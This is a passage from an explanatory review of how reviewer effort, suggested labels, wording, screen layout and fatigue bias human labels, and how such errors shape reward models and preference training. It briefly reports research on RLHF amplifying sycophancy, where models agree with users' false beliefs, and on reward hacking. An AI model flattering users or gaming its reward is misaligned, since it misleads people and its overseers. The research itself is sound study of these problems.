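The reviewer must also judge each output against a remembered standard, which recent items can shift. Eckman, Beck and colleagues describe in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022) an experiment in which people labelled 51% of middling tweets as hate speech if less hateful ones came first, but only 33% if more hateful ones came first. They call this only "some evidence" that order matters.

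Approving is also often easier than rejecting, because approval ends the task while rejection may open a form. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to approve or deny an AI agent's requests on an ordinary prompt. The volunteers approved 92% of the harmless requests and 55% of the harmful ones.

Researchers have studied how unequal effort and suggested answers affect people who check AI output or label text, and how split questions affect people who label tweets. The arguments about wording and button order rely mainly on evidence from surveys.

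### When rejecting takes more work

Suppose a reviewer wants to be right but has to fill in a form after every rejection. Let k be the cost of the form, as a fraction of the value the reviewer places on a correct label. If the reviewer thinks an output is bad with probability p, rejecting it is worth p − k and approving it is worth 1 − p. Rejection is worthwhile only if:

p − k > 1 − p, or p > (1 + k) / 2

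Without a form, the reviewer rejects anything more likely to be bad than good. If the form costs a fifth of the value of being right, the reviewer rejects only outputs that are at least 60% likely to be bad. In signal detection terms, the form raises the criterion, c, and leaves sensitivity, d′, unchanged. If half of all outputs are bad, c = ln[(1 + k) / (1 − k)] / d′. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, this gives:

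| Cost of the form (k) | Rejects if chance of being bad exceeds | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 79% | 11% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 81% |

A mildly annoying form reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so accuracy barely changes. A more burdensome form makes the reviewer miss twice as many bad outputs but lowers accuracy by only three points.

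Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how extra work affected 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure attributed to an AI, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533", which the participant marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, basing the mistakes on those of real language models, so they knew which figures were wrong.

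They varied three things at random:

- Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, on which everyone saw the same four wrong figures and three correct ones.

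Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, as expected from the calculation above. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. In the raw results, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for those who didn't have to enter anything (p = 0.028). A regression that adjusted for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent found no significant difference in accuracy.

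Beck and colleagues make this sound worse in their abstract, where they write that the requirement "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions" and leave out the drop in undeserved rejections. In the results section, they describe only a "weak tendency" to avoid work by reporting fewer errors.

The small gain in raw accuracy isn't a good argument for forms either. One of the correct figures came from a BlackBerry table that participants could judge only if they knew two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and just 21% got it right. If the four wrong figures were one of each type the researchers describe, this table accounts for about four-fifths of all rejections of correct figures. Anything that made people less willing to reject would have improved their score on it, even if they understood it no better.

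Whether participants caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the form. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions, even though those definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

Neither the early errors nor the bonus had a clear effect. People who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were no better at catching later errors. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have checked each figure separately, or held beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

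About 1,230 participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more favourable views caught fewer errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for the other factors. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so another difference between participants may explain the result.

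The experiment was also short, and entering a correction may be much more of a nuisance after several hundred tables than in a set of ten.

### Suggested answers

Everyone in the emissions experiment saw a suggested figure, so the results can't show how much the suggestions influenced people. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A label prefilled by a model could have this effect even if the reviewer is free to change it.

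Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggested labels on 410 people recruited online. Participants read excerpts from community discussions and chose the themes that applied, such as vaccine hesitancy. A control group saw no suggestions. Other participants saw a language model's suggestions, either as a list of tags, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted among the possible answers. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

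Seeing the model's suggestions made participants' majority labels overlap much more with the model's own.

Participants who saw suggestions from GPT-4 don't seem to have simply clicked through. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt in the main set, compared with 54 seconds for the control group, though they also had to rate the suggestions. They were no more likely to fail the questions that checked their understanding, and they felt more confident in their answers.

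More than one set of themes could be reasonable for an excerpt, so the shift doesn't prove that the labels became worse. But the model had influenced the labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used them to grade model performance, the measured performance rose significantly, at least partly because of that influence.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers stay critical when shown suggested labels. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a study by a different team from the one behind the emissions experiment. In two rounds of 100 tweets, 21 students marked each tweet as unrelated, neutral, supportive or critical towards government measures during the pandemic. Seven saw no suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a fixed model, and seven saw suggestions from a model retrained on their own labels during the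 second round.

The students' acceptance rate hardly changed in the second round, going from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% with the retrained one. It should have risen if they had come to trust the model too much. They also made many corrections, with students using the fixed model changing 99 suggestions from neutral to unrelated, for example.

A stable acceptance rate is evidence against growing trust, but it can't rule out anchoring that was present from the first tweet. The control tweets can't rule it out either. Students with the fixed model labelled 91% of them correctly, compared with 71% for students without suggestions. But the researchers had trained the model on these same expert-labelled tweets, and its suggestions were right on 97% of them, so only about two of the 60 tested whether a student would reject a mistake. On expert-labelled tweets held back from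 training, the model was right 68% of the time.

The researchers also removed one student who spent less than a second per tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. That was sensible if they wanted a clean dataset, but it makes suggestions look safer than they would be in a project that didn't check for such behaviour.

Suggestions can also help reviewers notice things they would otherwise miss. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, compared reviewers' routine labels with corrected ones. The routine labels were usually right, but for many attributes reviewers had missed about half of the examples. A language model caught some of these omissions, such as a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. The comparison concentrated on cases where the model and the reviewers disagreed, so it probably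 exaggerates how much reviewers miss in general. Reviewers saw the model's labels only after making their initial judgements, so the labels could not anchor those judgements.

Agreement between reviewers is a poor test of whether suggestions have improved the labels, because seeing the same suggestion can pull two reviewers towards the same mistake. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two reviewers checked a model's emotion labels for 40 texts. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70% to 80% of the time. The team then tried hiding the model's labels, but showed them again for another 160 texts.

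### Question wording and button order

Survey researchers have long known that small changes in wording can alter people's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. The two questions are logical opposites, but the choice of verb affects how people respond.

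By analogy with the survey findings, a reviewer might reject more or fewer outputs when asked "Is this answer unsafe?" than when asked "Is this answer acceptable?", but the findings don't establish which wording would be stricter for AI outputs. Wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts, so it probably affects labels for harm or helpfulness more than a check of an emissions figure.

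Kern and colleagues also list button arrangement among the details that can change labels, although their experiment didn't vary it. One reason to expect an effect is that survey respondents tend to choose answers near the top of a list. Another is that Copilot Arena users tended to choose the top completion, although its easier keystroke may have caused part of that preference.

Neither closely matches a screen with two familiar buttons. A survey respondent may read a list of answers once, while a reviewer may use the same two buttons thousands of times. Practice could remove the advantage of being listed first. It could also make approval a habit, especially if nearly all outputs are acceptable.

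### Splitting questions over screens

Developers often want several labels for one output, such as whether it is unsafe and whether it is rude, and can ask for them all together or one at a time. *Improving labeling through social science insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) compared these designs using the same tweet experiment that Eckman and colleagues had presented. The 1,007 participants each labelled the same 20 tweets.

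Participants called 46.6% of tweets hateful when the question about hate speech came first, but 39.3% when it came second. Each tweet ended up with at most one of the two labels, so we can work out how many received neither:

| Design | Hate speech | Offensive but not hateful | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with all the options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech question first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
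| Offensive language question first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The designs differed both in the order of the questions and in which answer ended the task. In the slides by Eckman and colleagues, when the hate speech question came first, a participant who answered "yes" was finished with the tweet, while one who answered "no" had to say whether it was offensive. When the offensive language question came first, "no" ended the task and "yes" led to the question about hate speech.

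A participant in a hurry could therefore save a click by answering "yes, hateful" in one design and "no, not offensive" in the other. The last column of the table fits this explanation, because many more tweets received neither label when "no" was the quicker answer. The design that asked about offensive language first also gave participants no way to label a tweet hateful but not offensive. The 7.3-point gap therefore can't be attributed to question order alone.

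Kern and colleagues removed the shortcut by always asking both questions in a larger experiment, which also supplied the tweet data on fatigue discussed earlier. When the questions alternated on separate screens, participants called 29.6% of tweets hateful if the hate speech question came first and 28.2% if it came second. For offensive language, the order made almost no difference (58.5% and 58.8%).

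Even the 1.4-point gap for hate speech may be due to chance. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93, which would make the gap highly significant. But a simple calculation gives only about 2.1, and that assumes all 17,950 labels in the comparison are independent, which labels from the same person usually aren't. Unequal effort probably explains part of the much larger gap in 2022, though the two experiments also used different tweets.

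Putting both questions on one screen made a bigger difference than changing their order. Participants then called 26.8% of tweets hateful and only 51.6% offensive, the latter about seven points fewer than on separate screens. The single screen asked them to select every label that applied, so someone who had already selected "hate speech" may not have bothered to add "offensive language". A separate screen required an answer. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design because it takes the fewest clicks. They also trained models on the labels from each design and found that the models' predictions differed.

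An overall verdict might also influence the more detailed judgements that follow it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a screen on which reviewers give a rewritten safety rule six separate ratings before judging whether it means the same as the original. The ratings come first so that the overall verdict can't anchor them, although they could still influence the verdict.

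### One output at a time or two side by side

Reviewers have less need to remember a standard when they see two outputs side by side, so we might expect their labels to be more consistent. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested this with professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The translators judged mostly machine translations, from Chinese into English and from English into German. The same three translators judged each passage in three formats: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two, with ties allowed.

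The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. They also measured how consistently a translator marked the same error when it appeared in two translations of one passage.

| Measure | Languages | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on which is better | Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
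| Agreement on which is better | English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Same error marked consistently | Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Same error marked consistently | English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties | Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties | English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Choosing between two translations produced only slightly more agreement than marking them separately. The larger improvement was in how consistently translators marked errors. Translators who saw one translation at a time often marked a mistake in one version but missed it or marked it differently in another. On an approve-or-reject screen, this inconsistency could lead a reviewer to reject one output and approve another with the same fault.

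Missed errors can also create false differences in quality. If a translator marks a shared mistake in only one of two translations, the other appears better. This may be why there were fewer ties when translators reviewed one translation at a time.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Song and colleagues collected the one-at-a-time labels in 2023 and the side-by-side labels in 2024, and by then the translators had more experience and had already seen the texts. Consistency also improved between translations that had never appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German. Song and colleagues think seeing pairs may have sharpened the translators' standards, but practice could have had the same effect.

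All three formats gave the same winner in nine of the ten pairs of translation systems, and the exception involved a difference that was not statistically significant. Compared with marking errors in one translation at a time, choosing the better translation without marking errors took about 60% less time per translation, while marking errors in translations shown side by side took about 20% more. A developer who only wants to rank systems can therefore save a lot of work by asking reviewers only to choose the better translation, but loses the record of what was wrong.

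The small gain from choosing is consistent with Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, in which students judging chatbot answers reached similar levels of agreement in the two formats. However, the students often disagreed about different items in each format. The correlation between an item's level of disagreement in one format and in the other was only 0.2, and the sets of strongly disputed items overlapped by about 25%. Only two students judged each item, so chance alone would make some items disputed in one format and not in the other.

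Removing disputed items barely changed how often a student's scores and direct choice implied the same preference, which rose from 60% to 62% of pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scoring and choosing may measure different aspects of quality. A developer therefore can't assume that an answer that wins a comparison would be approved on its own. A reviewer can correctly choose the better of two unsafe answers even though neither should reach a user.

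## How label errors enter trained models

A reward model learns only from the text of the outputs and the recorded verdicts. The effect of wrong labels on the model depends mostly on whether the errors are biased in one direction.

### Random flips shrink score gaps

Suppose that a share p of attentive reviewers would prefer answer A to answer B, and that each recorded choice has a probability ε of pointing the wrong way, whatever the answers are. A label can favour A because the reviewer preferred A and the label is right, with probability (1 − ε)p. It can also favour A because the reviewer preferred B and the label flipped, with probability ε(1 − p). Adding these gives:

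observed preference = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If 10% of labels are flipped at random (ε = 0.1), an answer with a true preference of 90% wins 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 82%, of the choices in the data. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is ln[share / (1 − share)], where "share" is the proportion of choices the better answer wins. The learned gap therefore shrinks from ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, to ln(0.82 / 0.18), or 1.52.

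| True preference | True gap | Preference in the data (ε = 0.1) | Learned gap | Share of gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 | 80% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 70% | 0.85 | 77% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% | 1.52 | 69% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89% | 2.11 | 46% |

When a fraction ε of labels is flipped, small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε of their size, and large gaps shrink proportionally more. With 10% flips, no learned gap can exceed 2.20, because an answer that should always lose still wins a tenth of its comparisons.

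With unlimited data, random label flips would not change which answer scores higher, as long as the flip rate ε is below 0.5. But they multiply the number of labels needed to tell a close pair from a tie by about 1 / (1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random draws from the Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, but less cleanly. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

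### Errors that lean one way

Systematic error moves the gap between two answers' reward scores in one direction instead of shrinking it. In the example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strained reviewers pick a comforting answer 53% of the time in what would otherwise be an even choice. A reward model that fits those labels scores the comforting answer higher by ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12.

The next stage of training can enlarge the advantage. Developers usually fine-tune the language model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty has strength λ and training works perfectly, an extra score of Δr multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δr/λ). As an illustration, an advantage of 0.12 raises the odds by 13% when λ = 1 but multiplies them by 3.3 when λ = 0.1. In the second case, the model would give two answers that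 were once equally likely in a ratio of 77 to 23.

A reward model can learn a reviewer's bias only from pairs of answers that differ in the relevant trait. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses models that agree with users' false beliefs, and shows that the reward for agreeing can come only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Similarly, a pair of equally comforting answers gives the reward model no information about comfort, however strained the reviewer is.

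An error rate that rises during a shift most affects the outputs that reviewers judge late. Suppose that 5% of labels flip early in a shift and 20% flip late. A true preference of 90% then produces a reward gap of 1.82 in the early labels and 1.05 in the late ones. If reviewers handle coding questions first and medical questions last, the reward model learns to separate good answers from bad ones less sharply in medicine than in coding. If software shuffles the questions, both topics have an average flip rate of 12.5%, and the formula for random flips applies to each.

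Drift in a reviewer's standard can also lower the scores of outputs reviewed later. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of one model's outputs in March and, having become stricter, 75% of an equally good model's outputs in April. A reward model trained to predict approval could score the March outputs higher by ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.75 / 0.25), or 0.29. Side-by-side comparison avoids most of this problem because the same reviewer judges both answers at the same time.

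### When a reward model can learn a layout bias

If reviewers favour answers on the left of the screen, a reward model can learn to reward text features that tended to appear there. It can't learn the preference for the left itself, because its input doesn't include the answers' positions. For example, if software always puts a newer model's answers on the left, and those answers use more headings, the reward model may learn to reward headings because of wins that were caused by position.

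The size of this unearned credit depends on how often the answer with the feature is on the favoured side. For pairs of equally good answers in which only one has headings, let s be the share in which that answer is on the favoured side. If the position bias b is small, the model learns a bonus for headings of about (2s − 1) × b. When b is 0.10, the bonus is 0.10 if the answer with headings is always on the favoured side, 0.05 if it is there three-quarters of the time, and zero if it is there half the time.

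Random placement keeps s close to 50%. With 10,000 such pairs, s would fall between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time, which limits the bonus to around 0.002. The position bias then acts as noise and slightly shrinks the score gaps.

Randomising which side each answer appears on doesn't correct for errors in how reviewers read the text. Some reviewers, for example, skip the ends of long answers. An answer with a mistake in its final paragraph would then win too often on either side, and the reward model could learn not to penalise such mistakes.

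A bias towards approval on approve-or-reject screens does little harm to a ranking if it affects all outputs about equally. In the earlier example, a burdensome rejection form raised approval of bad outputs from 16% to 33% and of good outputs from 84% to 94%. Both rose by about 1 on the log-odds scale that a reward model uses, so the gap between good and bad outputs hardly changed. The bias matters more if the developer uses a cut-off score to decide what is safe, or if only some kinds of output trigger the form.

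### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, using HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) reward models on each version. Each condition had five training runs for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

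Wu measured accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score, and reward margin, the average score of preferred answers minus that of rejected ones. According to fitted curves, the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell much more slowly:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs with a different winner from the clean model |
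|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 | – |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it barely changes as the gaps between scores shrink. It can also hide changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa picked a different winner in 11% of pairs, but nearly as many choices changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the flipped labels, since results also differ between training runs on identical data.

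Dividing every score by two would halve a reward model's margin without changing any ranking, so a halved margin doesn't prove that the model is half as useful. When a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, an ideal learner keeps at most 1 − 2ε of any gap, so its margin should halve by the time 25% are flipped. Gemma's margin took more flips to halve, so it must partly reflect how the model was trained. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more corruption, but two models with different designs are too few to establish this.

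The original labels, which served as the "clean" condition, contained many errors too. Wu notes that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's reviewers about 63% of the time and infers a baseline error rate of 10–15%. That estimate looks too low. If each pair had one right answer, and researchers and reviewers erred independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 24% of the time. Some of the disagreement, though, is probably a matter of taste.

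Random label flips also made DeBERTa rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. With 50% flipped, the labels carried no information about which answer people preferred, but the rank correlation between length and score was still 0.39. Random label noise can therefore bias the scores, because a model may rely on simple features of the text instead.

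*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a study of reward models that learn from graded preferences, ran a similar test on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. It replaced some labels on a seven-level scale with random ones to imitate fatigue or inattention. Three of the seven levels favour the wrong answer, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of the verdicts. With half replaced, average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, fell from 84% to 76%. With three-quarters replaced, it was still 72%.

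The same study moved labels one level up or down and found almost no damage, even when it moved all of them. It calls this "systematic" noise, but moves up and down were equally likely, so the errors had no overall direction. A one-level move can also turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse the winner. The result therefore gives little reassurance to a developer whose reviewers all lean the same way.

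### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of labels selectively. Flipping the labels of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly eliminated the signal in both models, and DeBERTa's winner differed from the clean model's in 40% of test pairs. The signal largely survived when the flipped pairs were those with the largest gaps, and DeBERTa's winner then differed in 23% of test pairs.

Reversing the close pairs surprisingly did more damage, and the Bradley-Terry loss alone doesn't explain why. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns, and under this loss a correctly labelled close pair does cause a larger update than a correctly labelled clear one. But a reversed clear pair causes a larger update still, because the model strongly favours the response that the reversed label marks as worse.

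Real labeling mistakes seem to cluster on pairs of responses that are close in quality. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found repeated "slightly better" verdicts so inconsistent that it tested its models only on the "much better" ones. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest score gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half, and 83% of those verdicts matched the human labels. Among the 20% with the smallest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on less than 40%.

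Wu reversed every label in the selected group, but reviewers who can't decide on close pairs should get only about half of them wrong. Consistent reversal is much more harmful than guessing. Something close to it could happen if the weaker of two closely matched models always appeared on the side of the screen that reviewers favour, but only if the bias were strong enough to reverse nearly every close verdict.

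Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that reward models can be trained without many close pairs, and that losing unreliable labels does less harm than training on reversed ones. When they removed pairs with small score gaps, the language models they trained performed better, as judged by GPT-4, despite the smaller dataset.

Wu's random flips were also artificial. They fell on obvious and difficult pairs alike, regardless of time, reviewer or screen position. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this way of simulating bad labels a "standard protocol". However, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real errors depend on the item, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Wu's curves show how a reward model responds to a known number of random errors, but they can't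 be used to estimate how much quality is lost because of hours worked or screen layout.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

A reward model with slightly wrong scores might still pick good answers. To test this, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model choose the best of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. A reward model trained on the unflipped labels then scored the chosen answers.

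With the original labels, choosing among 64 answers raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu flipped more labels, and at 50% it was effectively zero, so choosing with the reward model was no better than picking at random. This matches the formula, since 1 − 2ε is zero when ε is 0.5.

All the reward models nevertheless gave their chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It would happen with any scorer, because the highest of 64 random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of eight. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's own rising scores as evidence that the answers are improving.

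In this experiment, another reward model trained on the same dataset judged the answers instead of a person. It probably shares biases with the models it judged, such as a preference for longer answers, and it naturally gives higher scores to answers chosen by a model trained on the same clean labels. The finding that the gain disappears at 50% is reliable, but the smaller losses at 10% or 20% may not match what people would notice. Wu also used the scores only to select among finished answers, not to train a language model.

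### Five screens, five models

Wu's errors came from software, but Kern and colleagues trained models on labels that differed because people had used different screens. They collected the labels in late 2022, in the tweet experiment described earlier. Each of the 3,000 tweets got three labels in each of the five screen designs.

The researchers set aside 750 tweets for testing and used the other 2,250 for training. For each design, they fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, ten times on the labels collected with that design. They then tested every model on the labels from all five designs combined. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it.

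| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offence | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
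| All tweets for offence, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Models trained on labels from the single screen were the least accurate for offensive language, but by only two to three points. Models didn't do better when the test labels came from the design they had been trained on. We would expect some advantage there if they had learned patterns specific to that design.

Individual predictions differed more than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Kern and colleagues compared models' predictions on the test tweets using Krippendorff's alpha. For offensive language, models from the four designs with separate questions agreed closely with one another (alpha 0.86 to 0.90) but less with models from the single-screen design (0.68 to 0.75).

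This is good evidence that the single screen changed what the models learned. Each design had different reviewers, which would cause some disagreement regardless of layout, but the results from the other four designs agreed even though their reviewers differed too. Reviewers using the single screen applied the offensive label less often, and the models trained on their labels seem to have learned to do the same.

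The evidence for hate speech is much weaker. Alphas between designs ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and no design stood out. Ordinary differences between groups of reviewers could account for that range. Kern and colleagues had no second group using the same design to measure those differences.

They also looked at how quickly models improved with more training data. Hate speech models trained on labels from the last design in the table needed more data to perform acceptably. Reviewers using that design judged hate speech on their second pass through the tweets, so tiredness is one possible reason. But the researchers trained only one model at each data size, and they saw no similar delay for offensive language in the design where reviewers judged it second.

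Another possible sign of fatigue was that models for detecting offensive language scored lower when the test labels came from reviewers who had judged offensiveness on their second pass. Kern and colleagues suspected boredom or tiredness, but neither they nor Beck and colleagues, in the follow-up described earlier, could confirm it.

The experiment is four years old and used small classifiers and tweets, not reward models and chatbot answers. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested language models as reviewers, giving seven of them 3,000 tweets in twelve task designs. The median kappa was 0.91 when a model relabelled the tweets in the same design and 0.76 between designs. The designs caused more variation in the models' labels than five versions of the screen had caused in human labels. Replacing people with models therefore doesn't remove the effect of task design, though this later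 study examined the labels and not models trained on them.

### Training that allows for flips

Developers can try to correct for label errors during training. Much of this work builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Standard DPO treats every label as correct.

The simplest correction assumes that every label has the same known chance of being flipped. We can then reverse the earlier formula: p = (observed preference − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, an observed 82% becomes 90% again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which applies the same idea to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

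corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as recorded − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on correct labels. The guide suggests that ε is usually between 0.05 and 0.2. A developer who underestimates ε corrects too little. If ε is 0.2, for example, a true 90% appears as 74%, and a correction that assumes 0.1 raises it only to 80%.

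*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets the flip rate vary between pairs. Its method, FA-DPO, assumes that a reviewer forms a true preference, which an outside factor such as distraction may then reverse. It estimates the chance of reversal from the two answers' average length and difference in length, how predictable their text is to the language model, and how far apart their scores are. Training alternates between improving this estimate and improving the language model. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no influence, and above 50% the method can train towards the opposite of the recorded label.

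To simulate label errors, Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the altered data. The model trained with FA-DPO identified the better answer in 79% of clean test pairs, compared with 65% for plain DPO and 67% for the best of the other methods. Its answers also beat those of the model before preference training in 68.5% of comparisons, against 56% for plain DPO.

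However, the simulation suited FA-DPO, because Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using the same type of formula that FA-DPO estimates, based on the kinds of features it uses. When they made the test harder by restricting FA-DPO to length features, its estimated flip rates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones. Without added flips, a small model trained with FA-DPO was 73% accurate on UltraFeedback, compared with 68% for plain DPO, but both models' answers won 67% of the time. These experiments don't show that FA-DPO can find the errors human reviewers make.

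### Weighting reviewers by reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) models the reviewers instead of the pairs. Its method, RGPO, assumes that each pair has a hidden true verdict: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It also assumes that each reviewer has a fixed table of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of choosing A when A is better and a 20% chance of calling a tie. RGPO estimates the true verdicts from the recorded votes, uses them to estimate each reviewer's table, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

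RGPO drops pairs whose estimated verdict is a tie and gives somewhat more weight to those on which reliable reviewers agree. With the settings used for the main results, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a pair with a 3–2 vote between equally reliable reviewers 0.51, and an evenly split pair 0.50.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on human labels without adding any flips. On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 reviewers, RGPO raised the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama model from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests. With Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were much larger with SimPO, a training method that had performed badly on some of the data.

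Most of the benefit came from re-estimating the verdicts. With the weights alone, the Llama model scored 42.5% on Arena-Hard, slightly worse than plain DPO. Re-estimation raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so RGPO discarded many more disputed pairs. Simply removing the pairs that reviewers had said they were least confident about raised the score to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's.

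Results on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, raise further doubt about whether reliability explains the gains. The dataset doesn't identify reviewers, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one reviewer, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. RGPO still helped in most tests. Huang and colleagues argue that the groups scored differently, but dropping disputed pairs could also have produced the improvement.

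### Which errors fit the assumptions

Whether these methods can correct for fatigue or position bias depends on the form the error takes. None of them uses data on when a reviewer gave a label or which side of the screen an output appeared on.

| Error | Fixed flip rate | FA-DPO | RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lapses at a steady rate | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Decline during a session, shuffled items | Fits on average | Fits on average | Fits each reviewer's average |
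| More mistakes on long answers | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Position bias on close pairs, random sides | Rough fit | Closer fit | Rough fit |
| One reviewer's habit of choosing one side | Fits only with random sides | Fits only with random sides | Fits if A and B record the side |
| A lean that most reviewers share | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |

RGPO gives each reviewer a single reliability score, which can hide short lapses. If a reviewer is 95% accurate all morning except for a run of 20 labels where accuracy collapses, those 20 bad labels count almost as much as the good ones. If the method also used the order of the labels, it could reduce the weight of that block alone.

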